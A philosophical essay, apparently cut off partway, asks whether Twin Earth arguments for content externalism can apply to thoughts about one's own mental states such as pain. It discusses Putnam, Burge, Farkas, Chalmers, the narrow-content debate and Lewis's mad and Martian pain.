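# Self-knowledge and Twin Earth: can arguments for wide mental content be applied to the mind's own states?

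## Twin Earth, wide and narrow content, and thoughts about one's own mind

A Twin Earth argument compares two thinkers who are internally alike but in different environments, and concludes that their thoughts differ in content. The content of a thought is what it represents as being the case. For example, the belief that water is wet represents a certain liquid as having a certain property. The name comes from an imaginary planet that the philosopher Hilary Putnam described in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Philosophers have since used such cases as their main argument for content externalism, the view that the content of some thoughts depends partly on the thinker's physical or social environment.

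The standard cases vary something outside the thinker, such as a liquid, a metal or the local use of a word. But people also have thoughts about their own pains, beliefs and experiences, and a Twin Earth argument about those thoughts would have to vary a mental state. Whether such an argument could work depends on details of the original argument that are easy to overlook.

### Putnam's case

Putnam challenged two assumptions about meaning that theorists had long taken for granted. The first is that knowing a term's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a term's intension determines its extension, so that terms with the same intension must apply to the same things. A term's extension is the set of things it is true of, and its intension is, roughly, the concept that goes with it. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, "creature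 with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different intensions. Together the two assumptions imply that a speaker's psychological state determines what her words apply to. "Psychological state" here covers only states that do not presuppose the existence of any individual besides the subject. It excludes being jealous of a rival, because the rival has to exist.

Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where some people speak what sounds like English. The liquid in its lakes and rain is XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a long and complicated chemical formula, rather than H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water, and it quenches thirst just as well. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same there as at home, but after some chemistry they would report that on Twin Earth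 the word means XYZ.

The story can also be set in 1750, when nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth and has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" still applied to H2O in 1750, just as it did in 1950, and that his twin's word applied to XYZ. The two men are in the same psychological state, in the restricted sense, but their words have different extensions.

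Putnam denies that the word "water" covered both H2O and XYZ in 1750, because of how people introduce such words. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a great deal of research. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake. Chemistry later enabled people to notice the mistake, but it did not change the word's meaning. Some early critics were unpersuaded. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reports Eddy Zemach's complaint that pointing at a liquid in 1750 could not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam simply stipulates that it did.

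The answer also needs the world to cooperate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out, if some of the stuff in Earth's rivers had been H2O and some XYZ, "water" would have applied to both, and the two planets' words could have shared a reference. So the case works only for a word that aims at a kind with a common underlying nature, and only where there is such a nature to be found. (The human body is itself mostly water, which spoils the claim that the twins are exact duplicates. A version with aluminium, which Putnam also gives, avoids the problem.)

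Putnam's elm example does not depend on undiscovered chemistry. Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because he relies on other people in his community who can tell the trees apart. Philosophers call the use of a word deferential when its reference depends in this way on how others in the community use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a real case from American and British English, which switch the words "chicory" and "endive". An American and a Briton who know equally little about salad can therefore both say "chicory is scrumptious" and be praising different leaves.

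The inference from different reference to different content, which Putnam summed up by saying that meanings "just ain't in the head", goes like this:

1. Oscar and his twin are alike inside.
2. Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, and his twin's refers to XYZ.
3. Words with the same content have the same reference.
4. So the twins' words differ in content.
5. So what is inside a speaker does not settle the content of the speaker's words.

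The premise linking content to reference is the old assumption that intension determines extension, which we need not accept. Two people who say "I am hungry" refer to different people, but in a legitimate sense they mean the same thing. If "water" worked like "I", the twins could share a content and apply it to different liquids.

### From words to thoughts

So far the argument concerns words. Putnam described the twins as duplicates even in their thoughts. Tyler Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, argued against Putnam that their thoughts differ too. His Earth speaker, Adam, says "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope", and Adam's twin produces the same sounds. Since English has no word for the liquid on Twin Earth, Burge coins "twater". Adam hopes there is some water nearby, while his twin hopes there is some twater nearby.

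Burge denies that the two men have one hope directed at different stuff, though he agrees that some cases are like that. Suppose Alfred believes of the apple in front of him that it is wholesome. If we replace it with an apple that looks the same but is rotten inside, Alfred's belief goes from true to false, but he thinks of the apple in the same way as before. The content is the same and he applies it to a different thing. Burge's evidence that the water case is different is the way "water" behaves in reports of what Adam thinks. In "Adam hopes that there is some water nearby", we cannot safely replace "water" with "H2O" or "the liquid which covers two-thirds of the face of the earth", even though these pick out the same stuff, because Adam may not think of water under those descriptions. We therefore use the word to report how Adam thinks, as well as what his thought concerns. "Water" also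 differs from "this" and "I" because, within English, its extension does not change from one occasion of use to the next. Putnam had suggested that "water" means something like the same liquid as the water around here, but Burge replies that the water around here is just water, and "around here" adds nothing.

The contrast between Alfred and Adam matters for any attempt to extend the method. A Twin Earth argument has to show that swapping the thing a thought is about also changes the thought's content. Showing that the thought is now about something else is not enough, since that also happens in the apple case.

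Simon Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, accepts Burge's conclusion but thinks Burge has not established it even for water. He finds two arguments in Burge. The first is that the twin could not have acquired the concept of water, because he has never come across water and nobody around him has a word for it. Dierig objects that this relies on a theory of how people acquire concepts that Burge does not defend. The second argument is that if the twin had beliefs about water, many of them would be false while Oscar's matching beliefs were true, although both men formed their beliefs in equally successful ways. But people can act successfully on false beliefs. Someone who falsely believed that there was water within a kilometre, when the liquid there was XYZ, would still find something to drink.

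Dierig's repair uses a principle from Saul Kripke: if a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, the speaker believes what that sentence says. To report the belief in English, one has to translate the sentence. The twin assents to "There is water within one kilometre", which is true in his language because his word refers to XYZ. The English sentence that sounds the same is false of his surroundings. Translation preserves truth, so that English sentence is not the right translation. The twin's assent therefore supports crediting him with a belief about twater but not with one about water. An opponent could still say that he has both beliefs, since he would associate the same images and ways of recognising the stuff with each. Dierig answers that by this standard anyone who cannot tell elms from beeches would have a belief about beeches whenever they had the corresponding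 belief about elms, which is absurd. The repair seems good, but it depends almost entirely on the claim that the twins' words refer to different liquids, and it gives no reason to accept that claim to someone who doubts it.

Burge had already argued for externalism about thought in another way, by keeping the physical surroundings fixed and changing only what other people mean by a word. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction.

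Burge then imagines that the patient's life had gone exactly the same way up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, with the same physical history, the same pains and the same words passing through his head. In this imagined community, however, doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. Nobody there has taught the patient a word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the notion. Burge concludes that in this situation he has no beliefs about arthritis at all. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may well be true.

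This example has drawn more resistance than the one about water. Tim Crane and Kent Bach, among others, say that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh never had the ordinary concept. On their view, the patient has the same broader concept in both situations but uses the wrong word for it in the actual one. Dierig sets the case aside for this reason. Philosophers are also more divided on externalism as a whole than its textbook standing suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* cites a 2009 survey in which 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted externalism or leaned towards it, 20% favoured its denial, and the rest gave some other answer.

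### Wide and narrow content

Wide content is what a thought is about, so far as this depends on the thinker's surroundings. Oscar's belief that water is wet and his twin's matching belief differ in wide content. Narrow content is content that twins share whatever their surroundings. Content is distinct from attitude, which is the way someone holds it. A person who believes that it is raining and a person who hopes that it is raining have different attitudes to the same content. The usual Twin Earth arguments keep the attitude the same and change the content.

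Whether there is such a thing as narrow content is controversial. One influential proposal, from Stephen White and Jerry Fodor in the 1980s, models it as a function from environments to wide contents. For the thought that both twins express by saying "water is wet", part of the function looks like this:

| Environment in which the thinker acquired the concept | Liquid the concept is about | Wide content of the thought |
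|---|---|---|
| Earth | H2O | that H2O is wet |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | that XYZ is wet |

The narrow content is the whole pairing of environments with wide contents, and the twins share it. Each row gives the wide content that the function returns for that environment. The chemical formulas are our labels, since Oscar does not think of water as H2O. The input is the environment in which the thinker acquired the concept, not necessarily the thinker's current one. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, his water thoughts would still be about H2O the next morning, and he would mistake XYZ for it.

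The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on narrow content lists several difficulties with this proposal. It is hard to say what a thought's narrow content is, because the English words we would use to state it have wide contents. The function also has no truth conditions until we specify an environment. If Lake Superior held XYZ, the thought "Lake Superior is full of water" would be true for the twin and false for Oscar, although the narrow content is the same. One remedy is to ask, for each environment, whether the thought someone acquires there would be true there, and to treat the pattern of answers as the content. Another difficulty is that no human mind could use many of the functions from environments to contents, so the definition needs narrowing before it captures anything psychological. These difficulties don't show that the idea is hopeless, but the function is a model of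 what twins might share, not proof that they share it.

### Functional roles and causes

Twins are supposed to be alike inside, but philosophers disagree about how much this likeness must include. One common candidate is functional role, which is a state's pattern of causal links to stimuli, other inner states and behaviour.

An axe illustrates the difference between a functional role and its realiser. The example goes back to Aristotle, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) counts among the ancestors of functionalism. The form of an axe is whatever enables it to cut, and an axe can have a steel head or a flint one. Cutting corresponds to the role, and the steel or flint corresponds to the realiser, which in a mind is the physical state that fills the role in a given creature.

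Functionalism applies the same thought to mental states, holding that a state's functional role makes it the kind of mental state it is. In a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. Suppose that in humans the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres fills this role. Then C-fibre firing is the realiser of pain in humans, and a silicon creature could be in pain through a different realiser. The rival identity theory equates pain with a particular type of neural state, which seems to rule out pain in the silicon creature.

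The definition may seem circular, since it explains pain by mentioning a belief and a desire. David Lewis dealt with this by replacing every mental word with a variable. The definition then becomes the claim that there are states x, y, z and w such that injury tends to cause x, x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to cause wincing or moaning. Pain is whatever state plays the role of x.

Functional role alone does not explain why Oscar's thoughts concern H2O, since his twin's thoughts play the same role in his inner life. Causal theories of content try to explain this by holding that a concept is about whatever stands in the right causal or informational relation to its use. In the simplest version, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains the appeal of this idea with an example from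 Dennis Stampe. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she had the right part in producing it. It is hard to say which causes are the right ones. A fox in bad light or a blow to the head can also cause a thought of a dog, yet the thought does not mean "dog or fox or blow to the head". Theorists have appealed to normal conditions, biological function and dependencies among causal laws, but no solution is generally accepted. The theory still gives Putnam's verdict on Oscar and his twin fairly directly, because Oscar's use of his concept is causally related to H2O and his twin's is related to XYZ. The basic idea does not require the cause to lie outside the thinker's body.

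### Thoughts about one's own mind

A first-order state is a mental state that is not about the thinker's own mind, such as a pain or the belief that water is wet. A second-order thought is a thought about one's own first-order state, such as the thought that one is in pain.

Oscar can think that water is wet and then think that he has just had a thought about water. His twin has no concept of water, so he cannot have this second-order thought. The difference comes from the liquids on their planets, through the concept that both of Oscar's thoughts use, and not from anything special about the mind. (Whether someone moved between the planets would notice such a difference is a separate problem.) The thought that one is in pain, however, is not about a liquid. For the environment to affect its content in the way Putnam described, the pain itself must be the part of the environment that varies.

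The suggestion may sound odd because people seem to be much closer to their pains than to any liquid. Alex Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, separates two things that this closeness might amount to. Privileged access means that a person's beliefs about her own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other people's. Peculiar access means that she can know her own mental states in a way that others cannot. Someone who feels an itch does not need to watch herself scratch or look for the insect bite to know that she has it, whereas her friends have to rely on such evidence or on what she tells them.

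A person can have a special method of knowing something without having privileged access to it, because the method may be unreliable. Byrne imagines a clairvoyant who predicts the winners of horse races without evidence. The answers simply pop into his head, and most of them are wrong. Privileged access is only comparative. A novice astronomer may be poor at knowing that he sees a planet, because he confuses the pole star with Venus, and still do better in his own case than with a colleague, whose eyes might be shut. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* treats both ideas, having a special method and knowing one's own case better, as ways of spelling out "privileged access".

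Neither kind of access settles how a second-order thought comes to be about a particular mental state. David Armstrong and Paul Churchland both defended views that treat introspection as a sort of perception directed inwards. Byrne does not go that far, but he thinks it is a reasonable first hypothesis that causal mechanisms of detection link a person's mental states to her beliefs about them. Many deny this. If such mechanisms exist, a pain is related to the thought of it roughly as water is related to Oscar's thought of water, and a causal theory of content could cover both. Others hold that simply feeling a pain puts a person in a position to know that she feels it, without any detection. On that view, the comparison with water looks much weaker.

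Functionalism makes the comparison even more tempting. A state that fills the role of pain through a different realiser at least resembles a liquid that fills the lakes and quenches thirst but has a different chemistry. If a second-order thought is about a first-order state in much the way that a water thought is about water, can swapping the state, as Putnam swapped the liquid, result in a different thought?

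## Deciding what the twins must have in common

Putnam's argument starts from the premise that Oscar and his twin are alike inside. We need a more exact account of what that means before we can tell whether swapping a liquid, let alone a mental state, has changed a thought. If the twins differ internally as well as in their surroundings, an opponent of externalism can attribute any difference in their thoughts to the internal difference, but if they must share too much, there may be nothing left to vary. What we require them to share matters fairly little when the thing that varies is in a lake, but much more when it is inside the thinker.

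### Molecules and skin

Putnam made the twins alike "molecule for molecule", and most later writers have taken "inside" to mean inside the skin. This makes the conclusion strong. If two people with the same physical make-up can think different thoughts, then what someone thinks is not determined by the state of the body, or by anything that state determines, such as the state of the brain or the functional roles of its parts. The comparison would therefore count against both the identity theory and functionalism, at least as theories of what people think.

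Because Oscar's body contains water, he and his twin can't be exact physical duplicates, but philosophers still use the example. Farkas (2003), in *What Is Externalism?*, takes this as a sign that the example never depended on exact physical likeness. She mentions Putnam's 1981 version, in which the liquid on Twin Earth is 20 per cent grain alcohol and people there have a different body chemistry, so that they react to it as we do to water. The twins in that version are plainly not physical duplicates, but it seems to work as well as the original.

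In Farkas's own example, the relevant difference between the twins is inside their bodies. On Earth, a bacterium called meningococcus causes meningitis. Suppose that on Twin Earth a different bacterium causes a disease with exactly the same symptoms and effects. In 1750, when nobody knows about either bacterium, Oscar has meningitis and thinks that meningitis is a dangerous disease. His twin has the other disease and has a thought that he would put in the same words. Any reason for saying that the twins' water thoughts differ in content seems to apply here too.

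Someone might object that this case is irrelevant, because everybody agrees that people with different bodies can have different thoughts, and the surprising claim was that people with identical bodies can too. Farkas responds by comparing the identical bodies to identical neckties. If we also required the twins to wear identical neckties, we could claim that bodily states and neckties together do not determine what a person thinks. That claim is stronger than the usual one, but nobody would insist on it, because the argument works just as well without the neckties. Farkas thinks it also works without the identical bodies. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but she still has to say which bodily differences are as irrelevant as neckties and which would undermine the comparison.

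It may also not be enough for the twins to share every molecule. A dualist, who holds that minds are not physical, can accept that they do and attribute any difference in their thoughts to their souls rather than their environments. Putnam therefore told dualist readers to suppose that the twins also share their verbalised thoughts, sense-data and dispositions. But an argument meant to show that the twins think differently cannot start by assuming that they have the same thoughts. Farkas concludes that the skin is not the boundary between internal and external.

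### The subject's point of view

Farkas instead counts two people as twins if their situations are subjectively indistinguishable, meaning that if they swapped places, everything would look, taste and feel the same to them. Someone who woke up on Twin Earth would notice nothing odd, unlike someone who woke up on Mars. The twins in the meningitis case pass this test, and so do those in the grain-alcohol case, provided that they swap body chemistries too. Dualists can also accept the test, since it is not defined in terms of bodies.

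The choice of boundary affects what externalism implies about self-knowledge. People do not learn about their brains, or about the chemistry of lakes, by introspection. If the boundary is the skin, an internalist who says that brain states determine our thoughts has as much to explain about self-knowledge as an externalist. On Farkas's boundary, only the externalist has to say that thoughts can differ in ways their thinkers could not notice.

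Gomes and Parrott's *On Being Internally the Same* offers a framework for comparing such proposals. They call a mental state narrow if, whenever two agents are internally the same, either both are in the state or neither is. Internalists about a state claim that it is narrow, and externalists deny this. Each proposal defines "internally the same" differently, and Gomes and Parrott ask whether the resulting definition sensibly classifies familiar theories as internalist or externalist.

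Requiring the twins to be physically the same fails this check because of dualism. If thoughts can vary independently of the body, then physical duplicates can think differently, and the dualist counts as an externalist even though nothing outside the thinker is involved. Requiring functional sameness would likewise misclassify a dualist who thinks that thoughts can vary independently of functional role.

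Farkas later explained her proposal in terms of phenomenal character, so that twins are people with the same conscious experiences. Gomes and Parrott object that some philosophers think phenomenal character depends on the environment. On that view, seeing a glass of water and seeing a glass of XYZ are different experiences, because they represent different liquids. The two viewers would not count as twins, so a theory that takes externalism further than Putnam did would be classified as internalist about these experiences.

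Gomes and Parrott prefer to define twins by what introspection could reveal. Two agents are internally the same if it is impossible to know through introspection that their states are distinct. Farkas had objected that definitions of this kind would count all of a cat's experiences as alike, because a cat cannot introspect, and could count the tastes of two wines as alike if a drinker forgot the exact taste of the first before trying the second. Gomes and Parrott reply that the limits of a particular cat or drinker are irrelevant, because what matters is whether any possible subject could tell the states apart by introspection.

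This leaves them without an obvious explanation of why nobody could. If no possible visual system could tell a replica apple from a real one, we would expect the two to share a shape and colour. Gomes and Parrott answer that the explanation may lie in the nature of introspection rather than in the states, and that vision may be a poor model for introspection. This answer is reasonable, but it is harder to give if one's Twin Earth argument about mental states relies on introspection resembling perception.

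### Brains that run on pulses

All these proposals compare the twins at a single moment. Fisher (2007), in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, describes a case in which a momentary likeness means very little. Pulse World orbits a pulsar, a star that sweeps it with radiation 100 times a second. The pulses would scramble a human brain. The Pulselings, who evolved there, have brains much like ours but very different bodies, which their brains control properly only if the pulses continue.

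In Fisher's example, Paula, a Pulseling, is driving along a highway. She is giddy with excitement, enjoys the wind in her tentacles and is surprised that her exit has come so soon. Edna, a human on Earth, is playing the saxophone to an audience and is afraid of making a mistake. Fisher stipulates that at one moment, between two pulses, everything in Edna's head is exactly as it is in Paula's. It seems absurd to conclude that they have the same beliefs, feelings and experiences at that moment, so he argues that what is in the head at a time does not settle any of these.

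Fisher gives some reason to think the case is possible. A neuron that becomes highly active only when both of its inputs are stimulated would respond to either input alone if a regular pulse added some stimulation of its own. A pulse with the right mixture of such effects across a brain could make the same neurons perform completely different functions. Perhaps no actual radiation could do this without destroying the brain, but Fisher needs only the sort of possibility Putnam needed for XYZ.

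In *Internalism and the snapshot conception of phenomenal experience*, Bartlett accepts that the case is possible but denies that it refutes internalism about experience. An experience may be a process, like a caterpillar's metamorphosis, and an instant of a metamorphosis is not a metamorphosis. If so, Edna and Paula may have no experience at the instant when their brains match. If there are instantaneous experiences, perhaps theirs match at that instant too. His reply covers only experience, and he agrees that Edna and Paula differ mentally in many other ways.

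### Three kinds of twin

Chalmers gives a more general answer in *Twenty-First Excursus*, conceding Fisher's point about momentary duplicates but requiring twins to have more in common. Edna's brain and Paula's are in the same state, but the next state of Paula's brain will help her steer, while the next state of Edna's will help her play. Chalmers calls a tendency to go from one intrinsic state to another a local disposition. Because of the pulses, Edna and Paula have different local dispositions.

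He distinguishes three kinds of twin:

| Kind of twin | What they share | Oscar and his twin | Edna and Paula at the chosen moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic twins (i-twins) | All intrinsic properties | No, because their bodies contain different liquids | Yes, as far as the physical state of their heads goes |
| Dispositional twins (d-twins) | All intrinsic properties and local dispositions | No, for the same reason | No |
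| Functional-phenomenal twins (fp-twins) | Functional organisation, current functional state and conscious experiences | Yes | No |

A functional organisation consists of a set of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which later states and outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. Two systems can share a functional organisation even if they are made of different materials. Chalmers uses fp-twins for most purposes, partly because they include both Oscar and his twin and pairs of people who are identical except that one is twice the size of the other.

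Chalmers's answer requires internalists to allow that the environment helps to determine someone's mental states when, like the pulses, it affects how one inner state leads to the next. He thinks that this is acceptable, because distant surroundings and past history still make no difference except through such effects. His answer also seems a fair reply to Fisher's example. Oscar and his twin would go on thinking and acting in parallel, so they are not comparable to a pair whose brains match for an instant and then go on to different states.

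Anyone describing a twin case still has to decide what counts as part of the thinker. In an example from Andy Clark and Chalmers, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook as his memory. A second Otto with different notebook entries may be his functional twin if the notebook is part of the surroundings, but not if it is part of the cognitive system.

Chalmers uses this definition of twins to say which expressions behave like "water". He calls an expression Twin-Earthable if someone could use it non-deferentially while a possible twin, making the corresponding utterance, referred to something different. "Water" meets this condition, but he thinks that "zero" and several other expressions, including "conscious", do not. Someone's "zero" might refer to something else in a community with odd usage, but only if the speaker's reference depended on that community. Without the restriction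 to non-deferential use, which excludes such cases, almost every expression might qualify.

The twin does not have to use the same word, since Oscar's twin's "water" may be a different word that sounds the same. The twin may also live under different laws of nature, because ours may not allow XYZ. A Twin-Earthable expression need not differ in meaning between twins. If two twins were each the only conscious being in their world, "the only conscious being" would refer to a different person when each twin used it, but it would mean the same thing. As with Alfred's apple, a difference in reference does not guarantee a difference in content.

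### Why the two liquids must act alike

Oscar and his twin can differ in chemistry and in the bacteria they carry, but not in how their inner states respond to what happens to them, because a Twin Earth argument is meant to change what a thought is about without changing the thinker. XYZ therefore has to act on Oscar's twin just as water acts on Oscar. If XYZ were blue and bitter, Oscar's twin would have different experiences when he drank it, form different beliefs about it and might drink less of it. His word "water" would presumably mean something different from Oscar's, but an internalist could accept this. The twins' inner states would differ too, so the comparison would not show that the difference in meaning depends on the environment.

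The grain-alcohol story illustrates which likeness matters. A mixture that is one-fifth alcohol would not normally affect a drinker as water does, so Putnam changed the twins' bodies to give the liquid the right effects. He gave up sameness of molecules to keep sameness of functional role.

The twins' dispositions have to match as well as their actual reactions. Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, discusses Burge's example of a man, whom she calls Sebastian, who sees small shadows on a coloured surface. In an alternative version of his life, odd optical laws prevent visible shadows, and he sees cracks that look exactly the same. Burge holds that Sebastian acquires the concept of a shadow in one life and the concept of a crack in the other. Farkas points out that this would not threaten internalism if Sebastian checked by touch, since cracks and shadows feel different.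 The example would also fail against internalism if he had a tendency to check but never acted on it.

We also have to describe functional role in a way that leaves out the thing we mean to vary. If part of the role of Oscar's water thoughts were to be caused by H2O, XYZ could not fill the corresponding place in his twin's life, and the two men could not be functional twins. The role should include the effects of the liquid on Oscar's eyes and tongue, but not the chemistry behind those effects. In the meningitis case the relevant effects begin inside the body, so the line has to run between the infection and the rest of the thinker's psychology. If the varied item were a mental state, it would have to run between that state and the thoughts about it. (Twins who had to share all their conscious experiences could not differ in whether they were in pain, so fp-twins would be too alike for that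 purpose.)

Farkas thinks the need for matching dispositions defeats Twin Earth externalism. If Sebastian does not distinguish shadows from cracks and has no tendency to, it seems arbitrary to give him a concept that excludes either. He more plausibly has one concept that covers both, which she calls "crackdow". Otherwise, someone who had only ever met cracks less than half a centimetre deep would have a concept of shallow cracks, whether or not depth mattered to them. But if a difference does matter to the thinker, that is a fact about the thinker's own perspective, which the internalist can use.

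Farkas admits that water is a harder case, because people may intend "water" to refer to whatever has the same molecular structure as the liquid in front of them. But she thinks the word then changes its reference between twins much as "I" does, and so doesn't support externalism. Her argument is persuasive about Sebastian, but her treatment of water depends on the comparison with "I", which Burge rejects. Even if Burge is right, preserving functional role is not enough to make a Twin Earth case work. Unless the concept is also meant to pick out things by their underlying nature, the swap may produce a new instance of the same broad kind.

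### Doubts about narrow content

*Précis of narrow content* (Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne 2020) summarises a book-length case against the idea that the twins' thoughts, which play the same role, also share a narrow content. The case starts from the qualitative profile of a thought, which covers what the thought is like in itself and how it fits into the thinker's inner life, without mentioning any particular individuals. A way of assigning contents to thoughts is narrow if thoughts with the same profile always get the same content.

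Some narrow assignment of content trivially exists, because we could assign the same content to every thought. The interesting question is whether a narrow assignment can be useful, for example by helping to determine which thoughts are true. Two duplicates in the same world can both think "I am hungry" when only one of them is, so a shared content would have to be true or false relative to a thinker. In Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Loop Lady example, a woman's inner life repeats exactly, and her matching thoughts are true at some times and false at others, so the content's truth would have to be relative to a time as well.

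Their most discussed character, Mirror Man, is perfectly symmetrical. He has a human being on one side and a wax figure on the other, and he simultaneously has two matching thoughts of the form "that is human". One is true and the other is false, although the thinker, time and world are the same. A defender of narrow content could make truth relative to the individual thought. But then we could give every thought the same content and use the extra relativity to account for every difference in truth, which would make the notion of narrow content useless. Shared contents also couldn't explain why Mirror Man's left-hand thought follows from itself but not from the right-hand one.

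Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, reply that a thought's content must be something the thought actually represents. This rules out assigning "2 + 2 = 4" to everything, so the claim that thoughts have narrow contents is no longer trivial. They also suggest that Mirror Man's thoughts may have different contents after all. Each might pick out its object as the person who caused *this* experience, and the two experiences are different events inside him.

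The suggestion preserves the idea that a thinker's inner state settles some content, but it does not obviously give twins a content in common. Oscar's experiences and his twin's are different events, so contents that involve particular experiences could differ between them. Bourget and Mendelovici think that an internalist could instead keep the shared content and accept that its truth is relative to the individual thought. This position is coherent, but it makes narrow content look less like what we ordinarily mean by what someone thinks. The dispute is still open. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man a "formidable stumbling-block" for internalists, while *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that none of them refutes internalism.

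Most of the Twin Earth method works whether or not there is narrow content. Putnam's argument needs twins who are alike in a specified respect but whose thoughts differ in wide content. That respect can be functional role, even if the twins' thoughts share no content. Mirror Man is close to a Twin Earth case with both twins in one head. Without narrow content, we could still ask whether swapping a mental state changes the wide content of a thought about it, but we could not assume that the twins' thoughts also have the same content at some deeper level.

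## Varying a mental state instead of a liquid

A Twin Earth case for the thought that one is in pain would need two people whose thoughts work in the same way, but only one of whom has pain, while the other has a different state in its place. Putnam could change a liquid's chemistry without changing how people respond to it, but pain is much more closely connected to the person who has it. Arguably, no swap can work, because anything that could replace pain without disturbing the person's thoughts would itself be pain.

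### The argument against the swap

Nobody seems to have stated the whole argument in one place. Assembled from published parts, it goes like this:

1. In a Twin Earth case, the twins' concepts of pain must have the same functional role.
2. The functional role of the concept includes which first-order states trigger its use and what its use leads to.
3. So whatever replaces pain in the twin must have the same causes and effects as pain.
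4. A first-order state's functional role makes it the kind of state it is.
5. So the replacement is also pain, and nothing relevant has changed.

Step 1 applies to pain the requirement that Oscar and his twin already had to meet.

Functionalists usually support step 2 by appealing to pain's causal role. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, includes in that role both producing the judgement that one is in pain and enabling a person to recognise pain when it recurs. Bealer, in *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, quotes Sydney Shoemaker as holding that it is often part of a mental state's nature to make its subject aware of it in the right circumstances. If causing the judgement is part of pain's role, then the judgement's own role includes being caused by pain.

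Step 3 also depends on how we describe the trigger. We can't just call it "pain", for the same reason that the role of Oscar's water thoughts could not mention H2O. We have to describe it by its causes and effects. Burns and cuts bring it on, and it makes the person wince, want it to stop and look for a remedy. All of this happens to the thinker or in the thinker, so twins with the same functional role have to match in all of it. Water and XYZ can differ more than this, because a liquid, unlike pain, also has effects away from the thinker. XYZ could wear away rocks on the ocean floor faster than water does, and Oscar and his twin would still be twins as long as neither had any tendency to notice.

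Step 4 is the central claim of functionalism. If functionalism is right, pain is more like a corkscrew than like water. Something is water because of its microstructure, which could differ even if the liquid affected us in all the same ways. A corkscrew is anything that does a certain job, so if the corkscrews on Twin Earth contained a metal unknown on Earth, the twins' word "corkscrew" would still apply to the same kind of tool.

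### An itch, another realiser and another feel

Suppose Nora touches a hot pan. The burn causes pain, and the pain makes her snatch her hand away and judge "I am in pain". The table compares her with three possible twins, each of whom has a different state connected to that judgement.

| State | Usual causes | Usual effects | Judgement in the thinker's words | Is this person Nora's functional twin? | Is it a different kind of state from Nora's? |
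|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's pain | Burns, cuts, blows | Wincing, pulling away, wanting it to stop | "I am in pain" | (Nora herself) | (Nora's own state) |
| An itch | Insect bites, rough wool | Scratching | "I am in pain" | No | Yes |
| A state with pain's role and a silicon realiser | Same as Nora's | Same as Nora's | "I am in pain" | Yes | No if the role makes it pain, yes if the realiser does |
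| A state with pain's role and another feel | Same as Nora's | Same as Nora's | "I am in pain" | Yes, unless twins must also share experiences | No if functionalism is true, yes if the feel makes it pain |

The person with the itch says "I am in pain" when a mosquito bites him, and then scratches. On a causal theory of content, his judgement may well be about itches and so differ in content from Nora's. But his concept has a different functional role from hers, so an internalist would also expect its content to differ.

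Putnam faced a similar problem when he put alcohol in the lakes, and he solved it by changing the drinkers' bodies. We could similarly try changing the twin so that burns cause his itch instead of mosquito bites, and the itch makes him snatch his hand away, wince and long for it to end. He would then match Nora very well. But if functionalism is true, he would no longer have an itch, because each change that improves the match also makes his state less like an itch and more like a pain.

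A state with another feel might play pain's whole role but feel the way being tickled feels to Nora. Lewis would say that this describes nothing possible, at least in an ordinary human being. He holds that for a state to be pain and for it to feel painful are the same thing, so that a theory of what pain is already covers how it feels. Philosophers who think that feel and role can come apart reject step 4, and for them this swap is genuine. (Whether the two can come apart is a long dispute of its own.)

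### Martian pain and mad pain

The silicon twin is harder to judge, because functionalists disagree about what "pain" names. Two characters from Lewis's 1980 paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" help to separate the options. Lewis's Martian feels pain when someone pinches him and reacts much as we do, but he has no neurons. His body works by hydraulics, and his pain consists in the inflation of small cavities in his feet. Lewis's madman is a human being whose pain has the usual realiser but strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes his pain, which turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish to be rid of it.

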